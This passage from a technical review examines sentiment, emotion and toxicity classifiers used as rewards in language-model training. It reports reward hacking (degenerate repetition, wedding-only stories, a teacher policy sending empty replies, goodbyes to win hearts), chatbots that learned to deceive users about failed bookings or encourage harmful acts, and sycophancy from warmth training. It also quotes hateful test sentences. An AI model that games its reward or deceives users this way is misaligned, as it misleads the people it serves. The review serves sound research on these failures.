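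Replacing the classifier with a large language model might not remove the problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and to its negation in 37–71% of cases, for example naming Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They found that models process "not" by suppressing the original answer instead of using it to work out what to exclude. When the suppression is too weak, the models still give the original answer. These were not sentiment tests, so the percentages give little indication of how often a prompted model would misread a review.

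*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports a more favourable result from an automatic search for shortcuts. A language model proposes surface patterns, and a statistical step selects those associated with a label. Another model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the prediction changes, the classifier was using the pattern. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT was using nine of the ten patterns tested. The procedure found no shortcut in use on film-review sentiment.

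This is compatible with the failures on negation. The label on a film review records praise, so "wonderful" is relevant evidence there rather than a shortcut, and a rewrite that keeps the review's meaning will keep some praise in other words. In a story about a police station, the same word is much weaker evidence that anything good happens. Reliance on sentiment words can therefore be harmless on reviews but become a shortcut when a developer uses the classifier to reward fiction.

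### Names and pronouns

Some words change the score although they express no sentiment. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote eleven templates and filled them with names, family words and emotion words. This gave 8,640 sentences that form minimal pairs, such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". They had the sentences scored by 219 systems that 50 teams had submitted to a competition on emotion in tweets. The teams did not know what the extra sentences were for.

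Of the 219 systems, 36 scored how positive the writer felt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 22 consistently scored sentences about women higher than the same sentences about men, and 9 scored them lower. Twenty-nine gave lower scores to sentences with first names common among African Americans than to the same sentences with names common among European Americans, and 4 gave higher scores. Most of the systems for anger, fear and sadness scored the sentences with African American names higher. A very simple system that used only single words from the competition's own tweets also showed small gaps, so at least some of the bias was already in the labelled data.

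The gaps were usually small. When sentences with African American names scored lower in the 29 systems, the average gap was 0.011. The largest gap on any pair in the experiment, including the gender pairs, was 0.34. If a developer used such a score as the reward with β = 0.1, the ratio of favoured to disfavoured names would rise, under the optimal-policy formula, by 12% for a gap of 0.011 and thirtyfold for a gap of 0.34. At β = 0.01, even the small gap would triple the ratio. Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored fixed sentences and trained no language model, so these increases are calculated rather than observed.

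CheckList found similar effects in commercial products. Swapping a person's name in a tweet meaningfully changed Google's prediction in 15.1% of cases, and swapping a place name did so in 20.8%. RoBERTa's rates were 2.4% and 6.4%. The commercial services all treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. BERT always labelled them negative when the identity term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

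*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) extends the finding to ready-made tweet classifiers, including a sentiment model with more than four million downloads. These classifiers favoured names from some countries over names from less Westernised ones, often by a large margin. The study links the size of the bias to the perplexity that the underlying network assigns to the sentence. If that is the main cause, a classifier can penalise a name because it is rare in English text, even if no labeller judged it negatively.

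### Amazon reviews as a reward for fiction

Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews to reward a language model's continuations of book passages. They called the task "mock sentiment" because the classifier stood in for human labellers, which let them compute the reward exactly.

Without the KL penalty, the policy produced gibberish. In the printed samples, every prompt, whether about love or an exploding aircraft, led to the same output, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The average log-odds of a positive review were about 8, a probability of 99.97%. Adding a bonus for unpredictable output made the samples slightly more varied but no more readable. They contained strings of adverbs, the names Liam and Chloe, and the phrase "Love this ride".

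Some of these words are familiar from positive reviews, in which customers write that a product works instantly, that it assembles easily and that they love it. The policy seems to have kept the words typical of satisfied buyers and dropped the grammar, which added nothing to the score. The classifier was trained only on real reviews, so it had no examples from which to learn that a string of such words is not a review.

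With the penalty in place, the text was fluent but kept traces of the reviews, including praise that would score well in a review of a hotel or a book. In one prompt, a character called Ailia rises calmly to face a man called Gunnar. The untrained model continued with "I will not fight." The policy trained on the classifier's scores wrote, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In another sample, it described a local politician as "a real hero to the people in town" and then called him a real hero again.

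Labellers preferred text from the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to this policy's text in 77% of 1,024 passages, based on a majority vote of three labellers for each. The labelling instructions help to explain this preference, because they included criteria that an Amazon review label doesn't capture. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood implied by events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative.

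The 77% figure should be read with caution because the same pool of labellers supplied the training choices and the final verdicts. The human-trained policy had in effect been trained to suit its judges, a risk that Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged. Seven of its nine printed sentiment samples also mention a smile or someone smiling, compared with two of the nine from the classifier-trained policy and none from the untrained model. Training on human choices can therefore produce formulaic text too, though labellers clearly preferred it to the classifier-trained policy's text.

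Training on the Amazon classifier's score still seems to have made the stories happier in readers' eyes, though much less efficiently than training on human judgements. Labellers preferred the human-trained policy to the untrained model 88% of the time and to the classifier-trained policy 77% of the time. If preferences behave like chess ratings, where the odds of winning multiply, the classifier-trained policy would beat the untrained model about 69% of the time. This is only an estimate, because Ziegler and colleagues report no direct comparison.

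### The stories that ended in weddings

A policy can also exploit a sentiment score while writing good prose. The best-known example comes from a second-hand account of a GPT model that researchers at OpenAI accidentally overoptimised against a positive-sentiment reward. Whatever prompt the model received, its story reportedly ended at a wedding party. Usually the plot got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model abandoned the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

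The proposed explanation is that the reward model predicted sentiment poorly and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then score highest as the ending of any story. This takes little extra confidence. Suppose the reward model gives a wedding ending log-odds of 8 (a probability of 99.97%) and another happy ending log-odds of 6 (99.75%), and the reference model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding and the rest in the other way.

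With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, weddings rise to 0.7% of endings. At β = 0.2, the weight on each wedding is multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and weddings make up 96% of endings. With the probability itself as the reward and β = 0.2, they stay at about 0.1%. The classifier scores each story separately, so the reward for a wedding does not fall as more stories end in one.

The account doesn't give the value of β, the length of training or the number of outputs, so it is an anecdote and the explanation is a guess. But Ziegler and colleagues describe a similar collapse first-hand. In one of their runs with human labellers, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest human ratings while keeping its language natural. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy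 soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. This happened while the researchers were asleep. As in the wedding story, the output was fluent and on a single subject.

### Film reviews at several strengths

Ramamurthy and colleagues measured how the text changes as the limit on the policy loosens. They trained GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model, to continue film reviews positively. The reward was the score from a DistilBERT classifier trained on the same collection of reviews. The policy was given up to 64 tokens of a review and wrote 48 more. The training code adjusted β continually to hold the KL near a chosen target. The table gives averages over five PPO runs. The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1. The last column is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs in the output, so a lower figure means more repetition.

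| Target KL | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| untrained model | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| no limit | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

With a target of 0.1, the sentiment score rose by 0.11, while perplexity rose by 5% and diversity fell by 5%. Without a limit, the score rose by 0.35, perplexity rose by 30%, and diversity fell by a third. The policy had learned to insert stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Given a prompt praising the bleak realism of an Ingmar Bergman film about war, the unrestricted policy repeated "I highly recommend these movies!" and added ratings of 4 out of 5, 5 out of 5 and 10. It turned another prompt, about a jealous wife who disappears, into a review of a Christmas film, a "wonderful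 family movie with a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters".

Human readers confirmed both the gain and the cost. They rated 100 outputs from each model, with three readers per output, on a five-point scale:

| Text | Sentiment | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| untrained model | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| original reviews | 3.01 | 4.13 |

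The gain in sentiment was statistically significant with or without the penalty. The loss of coherence was small and not significant with the penalty, but significant without it. The readers agreed with each other only weakly, so small differences in the table mean little. But they found the text produced without the penalty much more positive, so the classifier's sentiment scores were broadly accurate. That text lost coherence and variety, which the reward did not measure.

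This failure is milder than the gibberish from the Amazon classifier, although neither run had a penalty. Ramamurthy and colleagues used film reviews for both the classifier and the policy, while Ziegler and colleagues used product reviews for the classifier and novels for the policy. The film-review runs lasted 64,000 steps of one token each, compared with two million complete outputs, and their learning rate was about a fourteenth as high. Their reported score cannot exceed 1, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. Any of these differences could explain the milder failure, and neither experiment isolates their effects.

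### What sets the limit

At moderate strength, a sentiment classifier can make text more positive without spoiling it. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) give further evidence of this in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*. They trained a larger GPT-2 on the positive logit of a DistilBERT film-review classifier. They also added small rewards for phrases that GPT-3.5 had marked as positive and small penalties for those it had marked as negative. They tested the model on openings from general web text and graded its output with a different classifier, trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

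For neutral openings, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 96%. For openings that the untrained model always continued negatively, it rose from 0% to 59%. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.8, and the measure of distinct word pairs fell only from 0.85 to 0.80. Plain PPO reached 94% for the first group of openings and 43% for the second, with a perplexity of 15.2, according to figures that Cao and colleagues took from earlier papers. The reward classifier and the grading classifier may make the same errors, because both were trained on film reviews. The reward was an unbounded logit, so an unbounded score does not by itself produce gibberish, at least in a single pass through 25,000 prompts.

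The classifier's accuracy seems to matter surprisingly little at this strength. Ramamurthy and colleagues retrained their reward classifier on a tenth of the data, used it to train a policy, and scored that policy with the original classifier. PPO's sentiment score was 0.598, compared with 0.605 when the original classifier supplied the reward, a difference well within the variation between runs. A policy that stays close to ordinary reviews probably rarely writes anything on which the two classifiers would disagree.

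Other training settings can matter more. In most of their runs, Ramamurthy and colleagues gave tokens near the start of an output less credit for the final score. When they gave every token full credit and kept the KL penalty, the sentiment score rose only from 0.605 to 0.651, but perplexity rose from 33.5 to 41.0, almost as high as with no penalty. A KL target that keeps the text fluent in one set-up may not do so in another.

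Training on the classifier's score stops being useful once the policy can raise its score only by means other than ordinary positive writing. This happens sooner when the policy's text differs more from the text the classifier learned from. A film review can become much more favourable and still be a normal film review. In a novel, the words of a satisfied customer sound wrong almost at once, and the Amazon classifier did not reward the happier scenes that labellers wanted.

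Developers who watch only the score and perplexity can miss the end of that range. Perplexity rose for the stock phrases in the film reviews, but it would probably not have revealed the wedding parties, because those stories were fluent. Reading the endings of twenty stories from unrelated prompts would have revealed them.

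## Emotion scores and rewards taken from the other speaker's reply

In the experiments described so far, the classifier scored the policy's own words. In a conversation, a developer can instead score the other speaker's next message, so the policy earns its reward when that speaker sounds pleased. Writing "wonderful" then helps only if it leads the listener to write something positive.

The formula for the optimal policy stays the same, except that r(y) becomes the average score of the listener's possible replies to output y, weighted by how likely each reply is. A model can raise this average by cheering the listener up, or by eliciting higher-scoring replies without changing how the listener feels, for instance by asking "Isn't that wonderful?"

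### A teacher that stopped talking

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model not trained as an assistant, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. After each student reply, a DistilBERT sentiment classifier scored the reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

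An ordinary KL penalty did not work well, because the reward outweighed it once the policy found a rewarding strategy. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy whose total KL over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student's replies were empty too. Each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5, while a delighted one would have scored close to 1. But the teacher's reward was the sum of the scores for all the replies, and empty exchanges are short, so more of them fit. If a spoken exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8, then 256 tokens hold six spoken exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The policy also switched from double to single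 line spacing, which fit more replies in. Averaging the scores instead of adding them would have removed this advantage.

A budget of 10 nats was too small for the policy to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the policy still used almost all of it to make empty replies more likely. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher by 88.7% to 11.3%, and to the 10-nat teacher by 84.7% to 15.3%. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, but this was an easy case because the trained teacher gave empty replies to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you".

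### Why a fixed budget buys a permanent change

The KL for a conversation is the sum of the KLs at each step, given everything written before. If the policy always takes a step to which the reference model gives probability q, that step adds ln(1/q) to the total. But a language model predicts the next line from the transcript so far, so after a few silent turns it assigns a higher probability to further silence.

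Suppose the reference model would leave the teacher's first line empty with probability 1/1,000, the second with probability 1/50, the third with probability 1/5, and every later one with probability 0.95. The first three empty lines have surprisals of 6.9, 3.9 and 1.6 nats. The next thirty add about 1.5 nats in total, so the whole conversation comes to about 14. If every empty line had been as surprising as the first, three of them would have come to more than 20 nats.

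An ordinary KL penalty has the same weakness. With β = 0.5, the penalty for those 14 nats is 7 points, so the silent teacher keeps 9 of its 16 points, compared with at most 6 for the talking one. A longer conversation widens the gap, because the policy incurs most of the penalty at the start but keeps earning reward until the end.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining with 512 tokens and the same total budget. This halved the KL allowed per token but did not make the teacher behave more normally. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. They advise developers to watch the total KL rather than the average per token.

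Staying close to the reference model also doesn't guarantee behaving like people. Ten nats of divergence is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference model produces it once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps giving empty replies. This behaviour is apparently more likely from Mixtral than from real teachers. A model that imitates people can't rule out everything they would never do, and has particular trouble ruling out simple patterns.

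They prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that mixes all computable predictors and gives each one a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its program in bits. For any predictor in the mixture, there is also a copy that behaves identically until some new event happens and then pursues reward. If describing the event, the reward and the target takes Δ extra bits, the copy has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. A policy can therefore switch to reward-seeking after the event while adding at most Δ bits to its KL divergence from the imitator. This limit does not depend on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. More data makes simple, unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly.

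As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the people being imitated. They have no practical way to compute this imitator. Their experiment supports the idea that a policy can exploit an imitator's tendency to treat simple patterns as plausible. It is weaker evidence that high-reward behaviour is usually simple, since silence received a high reward here only because of how the scores were added up.

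### What people said back to chatbots

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained new chatbots on a fixed set of 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot responses, collected from real people's conversations with more than 40 chatbots. For sentiment, they used DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis a text would contain. They gave each emoji a weight and used the weighted sum of DeepMoji's probabilities for the user's reply as the reward.

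The full reward combined sentiment with other signals, including how many times the user typed "ha" and whether the chatbot asked a question. Without a KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question and used the maximum of 30 tokens every turn, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" It could earn the question reward on its own, but it needed the user to laugh to earn the "ha" reward.

With the penalty, the chatbots wrote more plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful, sometimes without reason. One answered "hey, what's up?" by saying it was "so happy that you're not alone". The chatbot trained only on laughter became the most supportive and cheerful, though laughter remained very rare.

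Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate chatbot on each signal, always with the penalty. They recruited 90 crowd workers to chat with the bots and rate them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table gives some of the results.

| Reward | Quality | Sum of the five ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sentiment of the user's reply | 2.47 | 15.40 |
| chatbot asks questions | 2.29 | 14.71 |
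| words the user types | 2.11 | 13.70 |
| users' upvotes and downvotes | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| user's laughter | 1.96 | 12.98 |

Sentiment came first, but its lead over questions could be chance, because the sums have margins of error of about 1.5 points. A quality rating of 2.47 out of 7 is also poor. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that chatbots trained by reinforcement learning drew more of the favourable reactions they were rewarded for than the model they started from, but their quality ratings were no better.

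Meta ran a much larger experiment with a different sign of emotion, the heart that users can add to a chatbot's message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict these hearts. They then trained models on its score combined with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each one on at least a million prompts from live users.

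| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero, so the size of its 16% fall is hard to interpret, though the direction is clear.

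The heart predictor scores the chatbot's message rather than the user's reply, so the policy can again earn reward through its own choice of words. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a model answered a user's greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." The most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

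Across ten earlier models that had not been trained on its score, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. It also correctly predicted that the new models, which were trained on its score, would get more hearts. But Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers and considered it useful only for tone and style.

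### What the emotion labels record

Some emotion classifiers make much finer distinctions than positive and negative. GoEmotions, a widely used training set, has 27 emotions plus neutral. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports that three or five of 82 raters labelled each of its 58,009 Reddit comments, which have a median length of 12 tokens. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

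How developers combine the raters' answers changes how certain the labels look. According to GoEmotions' own statistics, 83% of its comments have a single label. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) counts every emotion in the raters' answers, and only 22% of its 6,567 GoEmotions comments have just one. The 83% figure probably excludes emotions that only one rater chose.

Older datasets have other weaknesses. *GoEmotions* (2020), which introduced the dataset of the same name, notes that some took their labels automatically from Twitter hashtags, and that the largest earlier hand-labelled set was noisy. The GoEmotions dataset is itself hard to learn from. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.55 on it, which its authors believed was the best to date. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found, and 1 is perfect. *Emo Pillars* also cites evidence that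 more labels fit a comment when the reader can't see its context.

Used as a reward, such a classifier may favour replies that state feelings outright. Suppose raters split two to one over whether "ok, I'll try that" expresses relief, but all agree that "thank you so much!" expresses gratitude. A well-calibrated classifier would give the first reply a probability of about 0.67 and the second perhaps 0.99, which are log-odds of 0.7 and 4.6. A policy could then get a higher reward by prompting thanks than by giving advice that someone quietly decides to follow.

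A model trained to name emotions can exploit the label set. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) rewarded a model for matching the emotion words in human descriptions. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words, because the metric ignored synonyms and each extra word gave it another chance to match. The researchers added a length penalty.

Classifiers can also wrongly score text about some groups of people, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test with African American names showed. Dialect could cause similar errors, as it does in toxicity scores, but their test couldn't detect them because its sentences differed only in a name.

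Errors in reading a user's emotions do more harm when they hide differences between responses. If a classifier overestimates one user's anger by the same small amount whatever the policy writes, the error cancels, because training depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* uses this comparison in its reward, scoring each response by the user's next emotion relative to the emotions that alternative responses produce. But if the classifier can't detect that user's pleasure, every response scores about the same, and the policy learns little about how to help them.

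### Simulated users with a mood score

Most recent work replaces the human listener with a language model that plays one. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated user a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each response, the simulator reasoned about how the user would feel and updated a mood score from 0 to 100. The reward was the score at the end of the conversation, divided by 100.

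RLVER's best run raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user's mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. By default, though, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The trained model almost matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on emotional support, but in more everyday chat it scored 62.1 to Gemini's 83.3. Much of the gain therefore seems specific to the kind of conversation used in training.

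The policy also came to praise and empathize with the user much more, according to DeepSeek-V3's classification of its responses, while still rarely giving advice. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That may be partly true, but a count of praise doesn't show whether the user deserved it. Versions that did not reason before answering tended to settle on stock reassurance such as "You're not alone". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *PEER* that reinforcement learning can amplify repetitive responses in emotional-support models.

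Policies trained with a stricter simulator, which accepted 33% of the policy's strategies instead of 52%, did worse even when tested with that same simulator. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stricter simulator gave a weak policy too little feedback to learn from.

Pleasing the user is the wrong goal in some conversations. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes scenes in which a user presses the model to give up a reasonable boundary. Its simulator tracks negative emotion and the state of the relationship, and each scene sets a realistic target for both. In the boundary scenes, the target is a less frustrated user, not a fully satisfied one. Exceeding the target earns no extra outcome reward. But the score has no separate term for whether the model kept the boundary, so it depends on the simulator not to reward giving in.

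Zhu and colleagues found that the 15 models they tested did well on comfort and rapport but poorly on boundaries. Their training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale where −100 is the failed state, 0 the starting state and 100 the target. It also improved results on two other tests, including the emotional-support test used for RLVER.

Other projects change what counts as a good response. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* adds up emotion scores over several future turns, so a response that helps later gets some credit. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a reward for sounding human. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new criteria for each turn and reports gains over RLVER's original reward, as judged by three models. The paper warns that the method could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive,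 and advises developers to watch for manipulation and over-reliance.

### Approval, warmth and accuracy

Chatbots easily learn to manipulate simulated users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure approval rather than emotion. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful and gave good ratings for encouragement. When only 2% of users were like this, it learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with the others. In another setting, it told users that failed bookings had gone through.

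Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real people would respond this way. It does show that a chatbot may learn to exploit such users even if they are a small minority. After training, the chatbots often did no worse on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

An empathy score may partly reward sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, found across its studies that when people perceived a model as sycophantic, they also tended to perceive it as empathetic.

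The clearest measurements of lost accuracy come from models trained on example responses rather than on a reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot responses in a warmer style and trained five models to imitate them. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same responses did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone doesn't explain the loss.

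The warm models kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that scored lower on the knowledge test. RLVER's best model also lost little in mathematics, falling from 77.8 to 76.6, and its instruction-following score fell from 70.4 to 68.6. Those results are reassuring about general ability, but they don't show whether the model would still correct a distressed user who had a fact wrong.

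The harm from warmth training may depend on how developers build the training data. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output. They reduced the problem by pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming responses, so the models saw examples of warmth without agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that their warm models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the original models did. Of the personal remarks they added to the questions, expressions of sadness widened the accuracy gap most, to 11.9 points. When a message combined an emotion with a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

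## Toxicity classifiers: swear words, identity terms and harm without either

Developers who want a language model to stop insulting people often reward it for a low toxicity score. Like sentiment scores, toxicity scores depend heavily on individual words. Swear words and the names of some groups raise the scores of even harmless sentences, while hostile sentences without such words can score low.

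### Swear words and insults

Unitary warns in its Detoxify documentation that the models will probably mark a comment as toxic if it contains swearing or insults, whatever the author's tone or intent. In an example from Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, but the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%.

A moderator could quickly dismiss this false positive, but training on the score can have a large effect. Under the optimal-policy formula, the "stupid" version becomes about 660,000 times rarer relative to the other version if the reward is the log-odds of being non-toxic and β = 1, and about 21,000 times rarer if the reward is the probability of being non-toxic and β = 0.1. Losing the word "stupid" does little harm, but a policy that avoids every insult may also be bad at writing an angry character or explaining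 why a remark was offensive.

Unitary also reports a score of 91.41% for "Women are not as smart as men." Detoxify can therefore detect a demeaning claim without swear words, but it scores the claim lower than the complaint about the essay. Training on log-odds with β = 1 would multiply the probability of the sexist sentence relative to the complaint by 31.

### Identity terms in harmless sentences

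In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Jigsaw's own researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues described a similar problem with words for groups of people. They examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. It gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

They traced the error to an imbalance in the data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic, so by Bayes' rule the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic should be about

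0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58%

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counted 868 such comments in the data, 57.4% of them labeled toxic. The share was about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual".

For a randomly chosen Wikipedia comment containing "gay", 58% is a sensible estimate of the chance that it is toxic. The classifier wrongly applied this association to sentences where the word is plainly harmless. Dixon and colleagues explain that the training data had too few harmless examples to correct it. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a brief statement such as "I am a gay man" resembled them in length.

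A classifier that used only this word would put the odds of toxicity about 13 times higher when the word appeared. With log-odds as the reward and β = 1, the policy would write harmless sentences about gay people roughly 13 times less often, compared with similar sentences about other people.

Perspective improved after its launch. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists toxicity scores from August 2017 of 0.20 for "I am a man" and 0.42 for "I am a woman", and reports great improvement three years later. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one that Jigsaw built to reduce bias. The later model was less biased against words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but some bias remained.

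In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, Perspective and those of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. In one experiment, they used 34 pairs of words to replace a marginalised group with a dominant one and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Words for most marginalised groups raised the toxicity score, by an average of 0.24 for "gay", but words for Latin American people often lowered it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. If the reward were one minus the toxicity score, a gap of 0.24 would change the ratio of the two sentences' probabilities by a factor of 11 after training with β = 0.1.

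The imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found persists in newer data. In HateXplain, a collection of short posts that the audit used, labellers marked 85% of the sentences containing these neutral group words as hate speech.

### Denying, quoting and opposing hate

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) adapted the CheckList method to hate speech. Its tests are based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and the final set has 3,728 sentences.

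In December 2020 they tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, which matches their definition of hate better than its toxicity score does. They counted scores above 50% as hateful. They also tested two BERT classifiers they had fine-tuned on different sets of labelled tweets. The table gives the percentage of sentences each classifier got right.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Perspective | BERT, first set | BERT, second set |
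| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate immigrants." | hateful | 98.6 | 88.6 | 90.7 |
| contempt that is only implied | hateful | 85.0 | 71.4 | 61.4 |
| hate with swearing | hateful | 100.0 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| swearing about lost keys and the like | harmless | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| "I live with two Muslims." | harmless | 84.1 | 20.6 | 58.7 |
| "I love immigrants." | harmless | 54.0 | 21.7 | 52.9 |
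| slurs that a group uses for itself | harmless | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| "No Muslim deserves to die." | harmless | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| objections that quote a hateful statement | harmless | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 |

Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It distinguished hateful from harmless swearing almost perfectly, so a classifier can learn the difference. But these results are for Perspective's identity attack score, and its toxicity score may treat swearing differently.

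The last two rows matter most for a chatbot that talks to hateful users. If a user calls a group disgusting, a policy trained on this score would probably lose reward for objecting to the insult but not for changing the subject. Objecting might still earn more than joining in, because two sentences above the 50% cut-off can have different scores, but training would favour changing the subject over both. Röttger and colleagues did not train a language model, so this is an inference from how the classifiers scored fixed sentences.

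Jigsaw has updated Perspective since then. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins tested the 2022 version on a new set of deliberately difficult sentences and compared it with simple prompts to the language model GPT-3. They still found "troubling shortcomings" in Perspective.

### Hostility in ordinary words

HateCheck's hateful sentences usually name the group they attack, which makes them easier to detect. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues included two collections where the hostility is mostly implicit. ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences, including a pseudo-scientific one that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains stereotypes and insinuations written by people. The table compares Perspective with Amazon's service.

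| Collection | Harmless text flagged: Perspective | Hateful text missed: Perspective | Harmless text flagged: Amazon | Hateful text missed: Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments (explicit, long) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| HateXplain (explicit, short) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
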